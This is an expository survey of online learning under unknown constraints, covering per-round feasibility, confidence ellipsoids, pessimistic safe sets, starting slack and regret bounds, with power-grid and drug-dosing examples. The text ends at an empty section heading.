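# Per-round feasibility guarantees for online learning with unknown constraints

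## What it means to stay inside an unknown limit at every round

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory about making decisions in sequence. In each of T rounds, an algorithm called the learner picks an action and then sees some feedback. Most of the theory assumes that the learner knows from the start which actions are allowed. Online learning with unknown constraints drops that assumption. The limit on actions depends on quantities that nobody has measured yet, and the learner must stay within it in every round, even while it is still finding out where the limit lies.

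Power grids are a standard application. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, describe controllers that manage electricity demand and must keep line flow and voltage within limits that depend on line parameters the controller typically does not know. Drug dosing has the same structure. A treatment has some benefit and some toxicity, and the toxicity must stay below a threshold, but the trial is partly meant to find out how toxic a given dose will be. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, note that a single unsafe decision in such settings can be catastrophic, so a good average over the whole trial is not enough.

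### Regret against the best feasible action

Most of the results concern two learning problems. In each round t of online convex optimization, the learner chooses a point x_t from a convex set X of d-dimensional vectors. It then sees a convex loss function f_t and incurs the loss f_t(x_t). The loss functions need not be related to one another, and an adversary may choose them. Because an adversary can make the loss of every action large, the learner aims for low regret rather than low total loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

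R(T) = Σ_t f_t(x_t) − min_x Σ_t f_t(x)

If regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, the average regret R(T)/T tends to zero. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses this average to compare regret with the error of one-off optimization. Zinkevich showed in 2003 that when the learner knows X, plain gradient descent with a projection onto X achieves regret of order √T.

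The linear bandit has simpler losses and less informative feedback. The loss is a linear function of the action, with fixed coefficients that the learner does not know. After each action, the learner sees only a noisy value of that action's loss, which is called bandit feedback. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), use rewards instead of losses, which only flips the sign, and they leave the noise out of the regret because the learner's actions cannot affect it.

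When there is a constraint, the minimum in the regret formula runs over feasible actions only. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) defines regret this way for quite general constraints, including ones that change with a context the learner observes. Its benchmark is the best single action that would have been safe in every round.

### The standard problem, and a small example

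Chaudhary and Kalathil set out the version that serves as the reference case here. There are m linear constraints, and an action x is feasible when

A x ≤ b

holds in every row. The learner knows the vector b and does not know the m × d matrix A. In a grid, a row might stand for one line, with its rating in b and the effect of each control on its load in A. After playing x_t the learner receives y_t = A x_t + w_t, where w_t is zero-mean noise. So it sees the whole loss function after each round but learns about the constraint only at the point where it acted, and only approximately. In the safe linear bandit, which Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, formulate with power-grid demand management in mind, the losses are unknown as well.

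A one-dimensional example is enough to follow most of the ideas. The action x lies between 0 and 1. The loss in every round is −x, so larger x is better. The constraint is a·x ≤ 0.5, and the true value of a is 1, but the learner initially knows only that a ≤ 2. Each round, it observes a·x with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Here x could represent a dose and a the toxicity per unit of dose.

Someone who knew a would play the optimum, x = 0.5, in every round. At first, the learner can be sure only that x ≤ 0.25 is safe, because 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. (Amani and colleagues construct their initial set of safe actions the same way in d dimensions, using a known bound on the length of the unknown parameter vector.) Staying at 0.25 forever would be safe, but regret would grow by 0.25 per round, reaching 2,500 after 10,000 rounds. Safety alone is therefore easy, but combining it with sublinear regret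 is hard. The benchmark also has to be feasible, because even a learner that knew a exactly would fall 0.5 further behind x = 1, the best action in all of [0, 1], in every round.

### One probability for the whole run

Per-round feasibility is the following requirement, for a failure probability δ that the designer picks:

P( A x_t ≤ b for all t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ

The words "for all" are inside the probability, so δ refers to the failure rate of whole runs, not individual rounds. With δ = 0.01, at least 99 runs in 100 contain no violations. The guarantee does not limit how many violations occur in the remaining runs or how large they are. If each round were instead safe with probability 99% separately, the expected number of violations over 1,000 rounds would be ten. If those failures were independent, the chance of a run with no violations would be about 1 in 23,000.

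*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) treats both the joint statement and a weaker guarantee in expectation, E[A x_t] ≤ b for every t. The expectation is over the learner's random choices and the noise that influenced them. In the small example, a learner that tossed a coin each round to choose between 0.25 and 0.75 would satisfy the weaker guarantee exactly but break the limit half the time.

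In the standard problem, the true value A x_t must not exceed b, but the noisy reading y_t may. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) states this explicitly for bandits, applying the threshold to the expected value of every selected action but not to individual readings. In the example, the true value at x = 0.5 is exactly 0.5, so if the noise is symmetric, about half the readings will be higher even though the constraint is met. This convention is right if the noise is measurement error. It is less suitable if the noise is part of the outcome, as when one patient reacts more strongly than another to the same dose.

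Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore require the realised cost to stay under the limit with probability at least 1 − δ in each round, which requires a margin for the noise. In the example, their tail bound with δ = 0.05 gives a margin of 0.1 × √(2 log 20) ≈ 0.245, which lowers the highest permissible action from 0.5 to about 0.255. (In their own model the noise shrinks with the dose, so low doses need a smaller margin.) Giving up half the usable range is a large loss, but for a toxicity limit this may be the requirement the designer had in mind. Zhang and colleagues point to a way to avoid the problem in some cases. If the constrained quantity is a yes-or-no failure indicator, its expected value is the probability of failure, so the limit on the mean caps that probability.

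### Why a small total of violations is not enough

Much of the work on constraints in online learning bounds the cumulative violation, which is the sum over rounds of the amount by which the learner exceeds the limit. This sum can be defined in several ways, and *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) distinguishes them with an example in which the constraint value, which should be at most zero, alternates between −1 and +1.

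| Measure | May safe rounds offset unsafe ones? | Value for −1, +1, −1, +1, … over T rounds (T even) |
|---|---|---|
| Net total | Yes, across the whole run | 0 |
| Largest total over any stretch of consecutive rounds | Only within the stretch | 1 |
| Hard violation (sum of the positive parts) | No | T/2 |

Half the rounds are unsafe, but the net total is zero. Aggarwal recommends the middle measure for resources that balance out over time, such as a battery that buffers an energy budget, but says it does not suit settings where no infeasible action is acceptable.

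A sublinear bound on hard violation does not guarantee per-round feasibility, even though safe rounds cannot cancel unsafe ones. If the learner in the small example plays x_t = 0.5 + 0.5/√t, it exceeds the limit by 0.5/√t in round t, so every round is unsafe. These excesses add up to roughly √T. Over 10,000 rounds the total is about 99, an average of less than 0.01 per round, and the average goes to zero as T grows. The learner's regret over those 10,000 rounds is about −99, because exceeding the limit lets it outperform the best feasible action. A smaller positive bound would not help, because any positive total can be spread over all T rounds. Only a hard violation of exactly zero, with probability at least 1 − δ, is equivalent to per-round feasibility.

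### From noisy readings to a confidence set

To move beyond x = 0.25 the learner has to estimate a. Take a single row of A, call it a, and let b from here on be the matching entry of the limit. The usual method is regularised least squares. Before round t, it picks the vector â_t that minimises

Σ (y_s − a·x_s)² + λ‖a‖²

over the rounds s played so far. The penalty λ > 0 pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, and in exchange the problem has a unique solution even when the data do not yet cover all d directions. That solution is

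â_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ x_s y_s, with V_t = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ.

In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019), Khezeli and Bitar call V_t the information matrix. Each play of x adds x xᵀ to it, so V_t grows in the directions the learner has tried and stays at λ in directions it has not tried. In the small example, V_t is a single number, λ plus the sum of the squared actions. A hundred plays at 0.25 add 6.25 and a hundred at 0.5 add 25, so cautious actions also yield less information.

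Playing any x that satisfies â_t·x ≤ b can break the true limit, because â_t is only an estimate of a. After 16 plays at 0.25, the estimate has a standard error of 0.1 (ignoring the small penalty), so an estimate of 0.9 would be unremarkable. It would allow x = 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, which breaks the true limit. More data shrink the error, but with symmetric noise the estimate still falls below the true a about half the time, whether after 16 readings or 16,000. In a two-dimensional simulation by Chaudhary and Kalathil, the region that the plain estimate marked as safe still extended beyond the true safe set after 10,000 rounds of exploration.

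What the learner needs is a set of parameters that contains the true one with high probability. The result that nearly all the work in this area uses comes from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. Write ‖z‖_V for the weighted length √(zᵀVz). Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true a lies in

C_t = { a : ‖a − â_t‖_V ≤ β_t }

in every round at once. The set is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate, narrow in well-explored directions and wide in the others. An adequate radius is

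β_t = R √( d log( (1 + tL²/λ) / δ ) ) + √λ · S.

Here R is the scale of the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. L bounds the length of any action, and S bounds the length of a. The first term accounts for the noise, and the second accounts for the bias towards zero that the penalty introduces. With m constraints, each row gets its own ellipsoid with δ/m in place of δ, so all m ellipsoids contain their true rows simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

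In the small example, with R = 0.1, L = 1, S = 2 (reading the initial knowledge as a bound on the size of a) and δ = λ = 0.01, the noise term is 0.40 after 1,000 rounds and 0.48 after a million, so the radius hardly grows while V_t keeps accumulating. The penalty term adds 0.2. It would add 2 if λ were 1, so λ needs to be chosen with some care. The designer must supply R, L and S beforehand, and the stated probability no longer holds if the true noise or the true a lies outside them.

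The phrase "in every round at once" is the hard part. The textbook confidence interval for a regression assumes that somebody fixed the measurement points in advance. Here the learner picks x_t on the basis of estimates that already contain past noise, so the points and the noise are entangled. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues remark that several earlier papers went wrong by overlooking this. Their proof starts by writing the estimation error as

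â_t − a = V_t⁻¹ S_t − λ V_t⁻¹ a, with S_t = Σ w_s x_s.

The √λ · S term comes from the last part. Each new noise term in S_t has mean zero given everything before it, including the choice of x_s, however the learner makes that choice. So for any fixed vector u, the quantity exp( u·S_t/R − ½ Σ (u·x_s)² ) has an expected value of at most 1. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, then average this quantity over all u with normally distributed weights. The average is large exactly when S_t is large relative to V_t, and its expected value is still at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.

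That would prove the bound for one round fixed in advance. To cover all rounds, the proof applies the same inequality at the first round, if any, in which the bound fails. The inequality still holds at this data-dependent time, so the probability that the bound ever fails is at most δ. One could instead assign each round t a separate failure probability, say in proportion to 1/t², but this would make the ellipsoids larger and the learner more cautious than necessary given the data.

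### The pessimistic set and why it is safe

The learner can now restrict itself to actions that would be feasible under every parameter it still considers possible. This is the pessimistic set:

P_t = { x in X : a·x ≤ b for every a in C_t }

As written it imposes infinitely many conditions, one for each a in the ellipsoid. They collapse into one per constraint:

â_t·x + β_t ‖x‖_V⁻¹ ≤ b

where ‖x‖_V⁻¹ = √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x). To see why, split a·x into â_t·x plus the error (a − â_t)·x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error by ‖a − â_t‖_V times ‖x‖_V⁻¹, a step that the university lecture notes *Lecture 8* write out, and inside the ellipsoid the first factor is at most β_t. Some a on the surface of the ellipsoid attains the bound exactly, so the single condition is neither stricter nor looser than the infinite family.

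The first term, â_t·x, is the best estimate of the constraint value of x, and the second is a safety margin. As Hutchinson and colleagues observe, the factor ‖x‖_V⁻¹ is small when the learner has often played in the direction of x and large when it has not, and β_t converts this factor into units of the constraint. In one dimension the condition is x·(â_t + β_t/√V_t) ≤ 0.5, so the learner acts as though a were at the upper end of its confidence interval. If the interval ran from 0.8 to 1.25, the learner could go up to x = 0.4. Before any data arrive, the upper end is 2, which gives the initial limit of 0.25.

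With probability at least 1 − δ, the true a lies in C_t for every row and every round. When it does, any action in P_t satisfies the true constraint, because it satisfies the constraint for every member of C_t. So with probability at least 1 − δ, all actions chosen from the pessimistic sets are feasible in every round, which proves the joint statement.

This safety argument holds however the learner chooses within P_t, whether it follows gradients, responds to an adversary, or even chooses badly. But P_t must contain at least one action in round 1, when there are no data. Sridharan and Yoo assume an initial set of actions that are safe under every candidate constraint, and state that learning is impossible without such a set.

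The same confidence set also gives an outer estimate, the optimistic set O_t, which contains every action that is feasible for at least one a in C_t. For a single linear constraint, changing the sign of the margin gives O_t as the set of x with â_t·x − β_t ‖x‖_V⁻¹ ≤ b. With the interval from 0.8 to 1.25, O_t extends up to x = 0.625. Sridharan and Yoo define both sets for arbitrary classes of constraint functions, replacing the ellipsoid with all the functions that still fit the data well enough. Whenever the confidence set contains the true constraint, the true feasible set contains P_t and lies within O_t, so the optimum is in O_t but may be outside P_t.

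For linear constraints, the two sets also differ in shape. Adding a norm to a linear function leaves it convex, so P_t is convex and a gradient method can project onto it. Subtracting the norm can make O_t nonconvex, which complicates any algorithm that searches over it. Regret depends on how quickly a learner closes the gap between the two sets and how much loss it incurs while doing so. The first algorithms had regret bounds of order T^{2/3}, and later ones for linear constraints reach about √T.

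## Finding a safe action to start from

In round 1 the learner has no readings, so its first action must be feasible under every constraint that its prior knowledge leaves possible. In the small example, without the knowledge that a ≤ 2, x = 0.01 breaks the limit of 0.5 if a = 51, and every other positive action breaks it for some value of a. Randomising does not help, because for any distribution over positive actions, a large enough a makes the chosen action almost certain to be unsafe. That leaves only x = 0, where a reading is pure noise because a·0 = 0 for every a.

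For this reason, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call knowledge of a safe action "absolutely necessary". Methods that only keep the total violation small don't need it. This knowledge comes in a few forms, some of which are equivalent.

### What the designer can know in advance

Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the learner knows one action x₀ that is available in every round, and its constraint value c₀ = a·x₀, which is strictly below the limit b. The difference s = b − c₀ is the starting slack. Knowing c₀ gives the component of a along x₀, so the learner has only d − 1 directions left to estimate. To show that neighbouring actions are safe, the learner also needs a bound S on the length of a, which they assume as well. Moving from x₀ to x changes the constraint value by at most S‖x − x₀‖, so every action within distance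 s/S of x₀ is safe. With a slack of 0.25 and S = 2, this distance is 0.125.

A norm bound can also identify safe starting actions when none has been tested. As in the small example, if b is positive, every action of length at most b/S is safe. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, point out that an algorithm by Moradipari and colleagues nominally requires only that the action set contain the origin, but that the safety proof for its first round needs the set to contain the whole ball of radius b/S.

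The designer can instead declare a whole initial set safe, as Sridharan and Yoo do. For a single linear constraint, they use the ball of radius b around the origin, which is equivalent to assuming the norm bound ‖a‖ ≤ 1. If ‖a‖ were greater than 1, the action b·a/‖a‖ would lie in the ball but have constraint value b‖a‖, which exceeds b. An operator may be able to justify the safe set from records of which settings caused no trouble, while a bound on a has to come from some understanding of the system.

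### When the safe set never grows

Knowing a safe action does not guarantee that the learner can ever move to another one. Sridharan and Yoo show this with a linear constraint a·x ≤ 0, where the learner knows that ‖a‖ ≤ 1 and that the action 0 is safe. Any other action x is unsafe if a = x/‖x‖, which the learner cannot rule out, so the pessimistic set in round 1 is {0}. The learner plays 0 and observes a·0 plus noise. Since a·0 = 0 for every candidate a, the observation rules out none of them, and the confidence set and pessimistic set stay the same in every later round.

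The learner's regret can be as large as the problem permits. Suppose the actions form the unit disc, the true a is (1, 0), and the loss is the first coordinate of the action. The best feasible action is (−1, 0), with a loss of −1 per round. The learner stays at 0, where the loss is 0, so its regret over T rounds is T.

The only difficulty in this problem is that the constraint value at 0 already equals the limit, which leaves the learner no slack to move. Gradient descent handles the losses, and least squares would estimate *a* quickly if the learner could move. If the limit were 0.1, the ball of radius 0.1 would be safe, and the learner could learn *a* from readings taken inside it.

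Positive slack does not always prevent the trap. Suppose the designer in the small example cannot assume toxicity is proportional to the dose. The candidates now include functions that equal x up to a dose of 0.25 and jump to 1 immediately above it. The dose 0.25 has a slack of 0.25, and the learner can measure toxicity at all lower doses to any precision. It still cannot rule out the jump, so it stays at or below 0.25, even if toxicity actually equals x and a dose of 0.5 would have been safe.

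Sridharan and Yoo's general result covers both cases. It concerns a set P* of actions with three properties:

- Every action in P* satisfies the true constraint.
- For every action outside P*, some candidate constraint agrees with the true one everywhere on P* and forbids that action.
- The best action in P* has a loss at least c higher than the best feasible action.

If such a set exists, any algorithm that guarantees feasibility in every round has regret of at least cT. The proof assumes that the learner's initial safe set is all of P*, which can only help it. Even if the learner knew the constraint perfectly on P*, it could not certify that any action outside P* is safe, so it stays inside and loses at least c per round. In the dosing example, P* is the interval from 0 to 0.25 and c is 0.25.

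The proof treats an action as playable only if every remaining candidate allows it. A learner allowed to fail with probability δ has slightly more freedom. It could play one particular action that some candidate rules out with probability up to δ, but it would still be stuck in all other runs.

They also show that traps of this kind account for failures of their own algorithm. Its regret bound includes a measure of how much loss the learner must accept to gain information about the constraint. If the average of this measure stays above zero as T grows, under every rule for turning a tempting action into a safe one, then a set P* exists and no safe algorithm achieves sublinear regret. This second result is narrower. It assumes that the loss is the same in every round, that each unsafe action has exactly the loss of the best safe one, and that the class of constraints has finite eluder dimension,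 which limits how many actions in a row can each bring substantially new information. It is also asymptotic, so it gives no rate for a run of fixed length.

A learner can get trapped at the safe action in a multi-armed bandit, where the actions are separate options ("arms") with unrelated costs. Pacchiano and colleagues observe that playing the safe arm yields no information about the others, however much slack it has. They therefore require the action set to be star-convex around x₀, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from x₀ to each of its other actions. The learner can then take a short step towards a distant action, and because the constraint is linear, measurements on the segment also give information about the distant action's cost.

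A learner can still handle a finite list of actions if the candidate constraints relate the actions, so that observing one gives information about others. Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two candidate constraints differ by at least some Δ₀ on an action in the initial safe set. The learner can then identify the true constraint without leaving that set, but the regret bound includes a factor of 1/Δ₀.

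### How starting slack enters the regret bounds

With a linear constraint and positive slack, the learner can make progress, and the amount of slack affects how much it loses on the way. Let x* be the best feasible action, and let m be the amount by which the learner's pessimistic estimate of its constraint value exceeds the true value. The estimate may then be as high as b + m, in which case the learner cannot play x* yet. It can play a mixture γx* + (1 − γ)x₀, whose pessimistic value is at most

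γ(b + m) + (1 − γ)(b − s).

A mixture that puts weight γ on x* and 1 − γ on x₀ stays within b as long as γ ≤ s/(s + m), where s is the slack at x₀ and m is the uncertainty about the constraint. If x₀ earns g less reward than x*, the mixture loses (1 − γ)g. At the largest allowed γ, this is at most m·g/s, or g/s units of reward per unit of uncertainty. With g = 0.5, m = 0.05 and s = 0.25, the learner can go 83% of the way to x* and loses 0.083 in that round. With half the slack, it can go 71% of the way and loses 0.143.

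Over a run, a good algorithm keeps the sum of such uncertainties to about d√T, apart from logarithms. Since not knowing the rewards costs about as much again, the total comes to (1 + g/s) times d√T. Published bounds vary in how they write the factor:

- Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, have exactly 1 + g/s, and interpret it as the price of always being safe. Their randomised algorithm is cheaper to compute and pays an additional √d.
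- Pacchiano and colleagues have 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s, where r₀ is the reward of x₀. They measure its shortfall from 1, the highest reward that any action could have, so the factor is larger when the best feasible action earns less than 1.
- Sridharan and Yoo have (d/b)√T. The slack here is b, because their starting point is the origin, and the reward gap has disappeared into a constant that bounds the largest possible difference in loss.

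The 1/b form suggests that an action near the limit is always a poor place to start, but the ratio g/s shows otherwise. In the small example, x = 0 has a slack of 0.5 and a reward gap of 0.5, while x = 0.25 has 0.25 and 0.25. The ratio is 1 for both. The expensive baseline is one that sits close to the limit and earns little. (Slack at the optimum is a separate quantity, and it may be zero in all of these bounds.)

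Pacchiano and colleagues ran simulations in ten dimensions with the zero vector as the safe action and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Learning was harder at the smaller limits, which is consistent with the bounds. However, the simulations do not isolate the effect of the slack, because changing the limit also moves the optimum, and at 0.8 the constraint no longer restricted the best action.

### A lower bound with slack in its own term

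All the bounds so far are upper bounds, and they do not show that the factor 1/s is unavoidable. In the other direction, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a linear problem on which its regret is at least

max( d√T / (8e²), (1 − r₀) / (21 s²) ).

T must be at least both d − 1 and 168e/(1 − r₀) times this maximum. Slack appears in a separate term and does not multiply √T, so for a fixed slack, the second term stays constant as T grows and the first eventually dominates. The 2020 paper had a similar bound for K arms with the constraint in expectation, the larger of √((K − 1)T)/27 and 1/(6s²). The later version adds the factor 1 − r₀, so the slack term is small when the baseline is already nearly optimal.

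The proof compares two problems in which the actions are mixtures over a few options and the limit applies to the mixture's average cost. In the first problem, one option exceeds the limit by 2s and is not worth using. In the second, that option's cost is 3s lower, which makes it safe and attractive. Because the readings have unit variance, the learner must try the option on the order of 1/s² times to tell which problem it faces. In the first problem, each trial loses reward proportional to 1 − r₀.

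The slack term matters most when the slack is very small relative to the length of the run. At a slack of about 4.7/√T, the smallest value the condition on T allows, the term equals (1 − r₀)T/457, which is linear in T. A safe learner then cannot achieve sublinear regret in the worst case, while an unconstrained learner could still achieve d√T regret.

Gangrade and Saligrama cite the earlier work by Pacchiano and colleagues for the statement that regret bounds must grow with 1/s. The theorem supports this for the separate term, but leaves open whether the √T/s in the upper bounds can be improved to something closer to √T + 1/s². Pacchiano and colleagues also leave open whether the quadratic dependence on slack in their lower bound is the best possible.

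### Using a baseline with an unknown constraint value

In practice the safe action is often whatever the organisation already does. Pacchiano and colleagues have in mind a company's current strategy, such as how it allocates resources, which is safe and performs reasonably well. In one of their applications, an app chooses when to notify its customers, and the cost reflects the chance that they tire of the messages and opt out. The existing notification schedule would be a natural x₀.

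Experience may show that a baseline is safe without showing by how much. The learner can then find the slack by playing x₀ repeatedly and averaging the readings. For noise of scale 1, the average after t rounds is within

w_t = √( 2 log(2T/δ) / t )

of c₀ in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. Pacchiano and colleagues stop as soon as the average plus 3w_t is at most b. Since the average may be too low by w_t, stopping implies c₀ + 2w_t ≤ b, so the error is at most half the slack and the estimated slack lies between s/2 and 3s/2. In the other direction, the rule must have stopped by the time 4w_t falls to s. The phase therefore lasts between 8 log(2T/δ)/s² and 32 log(2T/δ)/s² rounds. (They run a similar test for the baseline's reward, which can prolong the phase if r₀ is very close to 1.)

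The small example has a noise scale of 0.1, which divides these numbers by 100. With x₀ = 0.25, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the phase takes between 19 and 75 rounds. With a noise scale of 1, it could take more than 7,000 of the 10,000 rounds.

All of these rounds are safe if the baseline is safe, but the procedure cannot verify that the baseline is safe. If the true slack is zero, the stopping rule does not trigger and the learner keeps playing the baseline, which causes no violations but gives linear regret.

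Gangrade and Saligrama use a different stopping rule. They maintain a confidence interval for each constraint's slack and stop when every lower end is at least half the corresponding upper end. They take the smallest lower end as their estimate, so it lies between s/2 and s. This rule also takes on the order of 1/s² rounds and can be applied without knowing T. Pacchiano and colleagues can tolerate an overestimate because they use the estimated slack only to decide how strongly the algorithm should favour uncertain rewards. Safety still depends on the confidence set, so an error in the estimate affects only the regret.

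The estimation phase adds up to 32(1 − r₀) log(2T/δ)/s² to the regret. This bound has the same dependence on slack as the second term of the lower bound, but the constants differ greatly. For a million rounds and δ = 0.01, it is about 13,000 times as large as that term.

The following table shows the effect of halving the slack, using the formulas of Pacchiano and colleagues with r₀ = 0.5, noise of scale 1, a million rounds and δ = 0.01.

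| Starting slack | Factor on d√T in the upper bound | Slack term in the lower bound | Longest estimation phase (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.6 | 15,300 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2.4 | 61,200 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 9.5 | 244,700 |

Each halving nearly doubles the factor on d√T and quadruples the values in the other two columns. With several constraints, the smallest slack determines the factor, so one tight constraint raises the bound even if the baseline is far from the other limits.

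A designer who has more than one safe action can use g/s to choose between them. Suppose one has a slack of 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.1, and another has a slack of 0.3 and a gap of 0.6. The first gives a factor of 2 and the second a factor of 3. If their constraint values are unknown, the first takes nine times as many rounds to measure but loses a sixth as much reward per round, so its estimation phase loses 1.5 times as much reward in total. This loss grows only with log T, so in a long run the first action is the better start despite having a third of the slack.

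## What the learner can observe about the constraint

A learner with a safe starting action and some slack can begin to move, but how quickly it can move further depends on what it observes each time it acts. In the standard problem, it observes a noisy value of each constraint. Some systems provide more, such as exact values and gradients, while others provide only a yes-or-no answer or nothing about the constraint.

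### A noisy value at the played action

For these readings the learner can use the least-squares estimate and the margin β_t‖x‖_V⁻¹ from the standard problem. Using this estimate and margin requires a linear constraint, sub-Gaussian noise of known scale, and a known bound on the length of each row of A. In Sridharan and Yoo's analysis, having m constraints instead of one multiplies the regret bound by m.

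The margin shrinks only in directions that the learner has tried. Take a two-dimensional version of the small example with the same settings (R = 0.1, L = 1, S = 2, δ = λ = 0.01), and suppose the learner plays (0.25, 0) a hundred times. V_t is then diagonal with entries 6.26 and 0.01, and β_t is 0.73. Two actions of the same length now have very different margins:

- At (0.25, 0) the margin is 0.73 × 0.25/√6.26 ≈ 0.07.
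- At (0, 0.25) it is 0.73 × 0.25/√0.01 ≈ 1.81.

The bound ‖a‖ ≤ 2 already limits the constraint value at (0, 0.25) to 0.5, so the hundred readings added no information there. After 10,000 plays of (0.25, 0), the first margin falls to 0.008, while the second rises to 2.02 because β_t grows slowly with t. No number of readings at (0.25, 0) would help, because a = (1, 1) and a = (1, −1) produce the same readings at every action (x, 0). If the learner instead follows the first hundred plays with ten at (0, 0.25), the second margin drops to 0.23.

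This explains why Hutchinson and colleagues' algorithm shortens an action that may be unsafe until it is safe, rather than moving to the nearest safe action. Shortening preserves the action's direction, so the reading reduces the uncertainty that ruled out the full-length action.

The length of the action matters too. The noise has the same size everywhere, but the signal a·x grows with x. In one dimension, n readings at x give a standard error of 0.1/(x√n) for a. To bring this down to 0.05, the learner needs 16 readings at x = 0.5, 64 at 0.25 and 1,600 at 0.05. The most informative safe action is therefore the one at the limit. (If the safe starting action is not zero and the learner knows its constraint value, what counts is the distance from that action.)

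The learner also needs more precision near the limit. *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (2019) calculates the precision required when an algorithm's actions approach a linear boundary and the slack after t steps shrinks like 1/t. The estimation error must stay below that slack. Since the error falls as 1/√N with N readings, N must grow like t², so halving the distance to the limit takes four times as many readings. A further factor of (log t)² in N accounts for the random movement of the estimated boundary, and every action is then feasible with probability at least 1 − δ.

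### Exact values with gradients, or at several points

Exact readings need no averaging, and they allow the learner to handle some curved constraints. Hutchinson and Alizadeh, in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback*, consider a constraint g(x) ≤ 0 where the learner observes both g(x_t) and the gradient ∇g(x_t). They assume that the curvature of g lies between two known positive numbers, M and L. A single observation then bounds g at every other action. The lower bound is

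g(x_t) + ∇g(x_t)·(x − x_t) + (M/2)‖x − x_t‖²,

and the upper bound has L in place of M. The actions for which the upper bound is at most zero form the pessimistic set, and the lower bound gives the optimistic set in the same way.

Suppose g(x) = x² + 0.5x − 0.5, which puts the limit at x = 0.5, and the learner knows that the curvature is between 1 and 4. An observation at x = 0 places the limit between 0.39 and 0.62, and a second at x = 0.39 narrows this to between 0.493 and 0.504. The upper and lower bounds on g differ by (L − M)r²/2 at distance r from the observed action, so the learner gains precision by observing closer to the limit. Repeating an observation adds nothing. If the observations are exact and the curvature bounds are correct, every action the learner takes is safe with certainty.

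A gradient also keeps the learner from getting stuck when the starting action has no slack. Hutchinson and Alizadeh require only g(0) ≤ 0. If g(0) = 0 and the gradient is not zero, the learner knows which direction lowers g and can take a short step that way. If the gradient is also zero, 0 is the only feasible action, so the learner incurs no regret by staying there.

A learner that does not observe gradients can estimate them from values at d + 1 nearby points. In *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024), the learner plays x_t and d further actions, each a distance h away along one coordinate. The differences in value, divided by h, give a gradient estimate with an error of at most ½√d·L·h, and the learner widens its bounds on g to allow for this error. Because the learner plays all d + 1 points, all of them must be safe. It therefore needs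 a starting action with positive slack, a known lower bound on that slack, and a known radius around that action within which all actions are feasible.

This method needs exact values because h is very small, at most of order 1/T. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and h = 0.0001, each estimated slope would have a standard deviation of about 1,400. A larger h reduces the effect of the noise but increases the error from curvature. In one dimension with L = 4, choosing h = 0.025 keeps the curvature error below 0.05, but the learner would have to average 12,800 pairs of readings to reduce the standard deviation of the estimated slope to 0.05.

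### Yes-or-no answers

Sometimes the learner is told only whether an action was safe, particularly when people provide the feedback, as *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) notes. If each action has a fixed label, a learner that never breaks the limit sees only "safe". In the dosing example, "safe" at 0.25 is consistent with a limit of 0.26 and with a limit of 1. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) notes that such labels are hard to extrapolate, and assumes a known class of candidate safety functions to make learning feasible.

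Random answers can be more informative, because their frequency shows how close an action is to the limit. Sridharan and Yoo assume that the probability of the answer "unsafe" is

p = e^f / (1 + e^f),

where f is the constraint value and f ≤ 0 means that the action is feasible. Half the answers are "unsafe" at the limit, and 27% are when f = −1. The learner estimates f by logistic regression, which looks for the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. A confidence set can consist of all parameters that explain the answers nearly as well as the best fit. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) uses a set of this kind that contains the true parameter in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Given such a set, the safety proof for pessimistic sets works as before.

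The learner needs many more "safe" or "unsafe" answers than noisy readings of f. In large samples, one answer gives as much information as a reading with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the answer is "unsafe". This variance is 4 at the limit and 0.01 for the noisy readings in the small example, so 400 answers at the limit give about as much information as one of those readings. At f = −3, where fewer than 5% of the answers are "unsafe", the learner needs 5.5 times as many answers as at the limit. Here, too, safe actions are most informative close to the limit.

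A simple confidence ellipsoid is sized as if every answer came from the least informative action. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) applies logistic confidence sets to safe online classification, with a radius proportional to κ, a bound on 1/(p(1 − p)). In its setting κ is at most 6. If f could range from −5 to 5, κ would be about 150, and for a range from −10 to 10 it would be about 22,000. The designer therefore needs a fairly tight bound on f as well as the right formula for p.

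The acceptable rate of "unsafe" answers also depends on what an answer represents. If it is a reviewer's uncertain opinion, a 50% rate at the limit may be acceptable. If each "unsafe" answer is an actual injury, the designer would want to limit p itself. A 5% limit on p corresponds to f ≈ −2.9, where each answer carries about a fifth as much information as at f = 0.

### An answer that names one constraint

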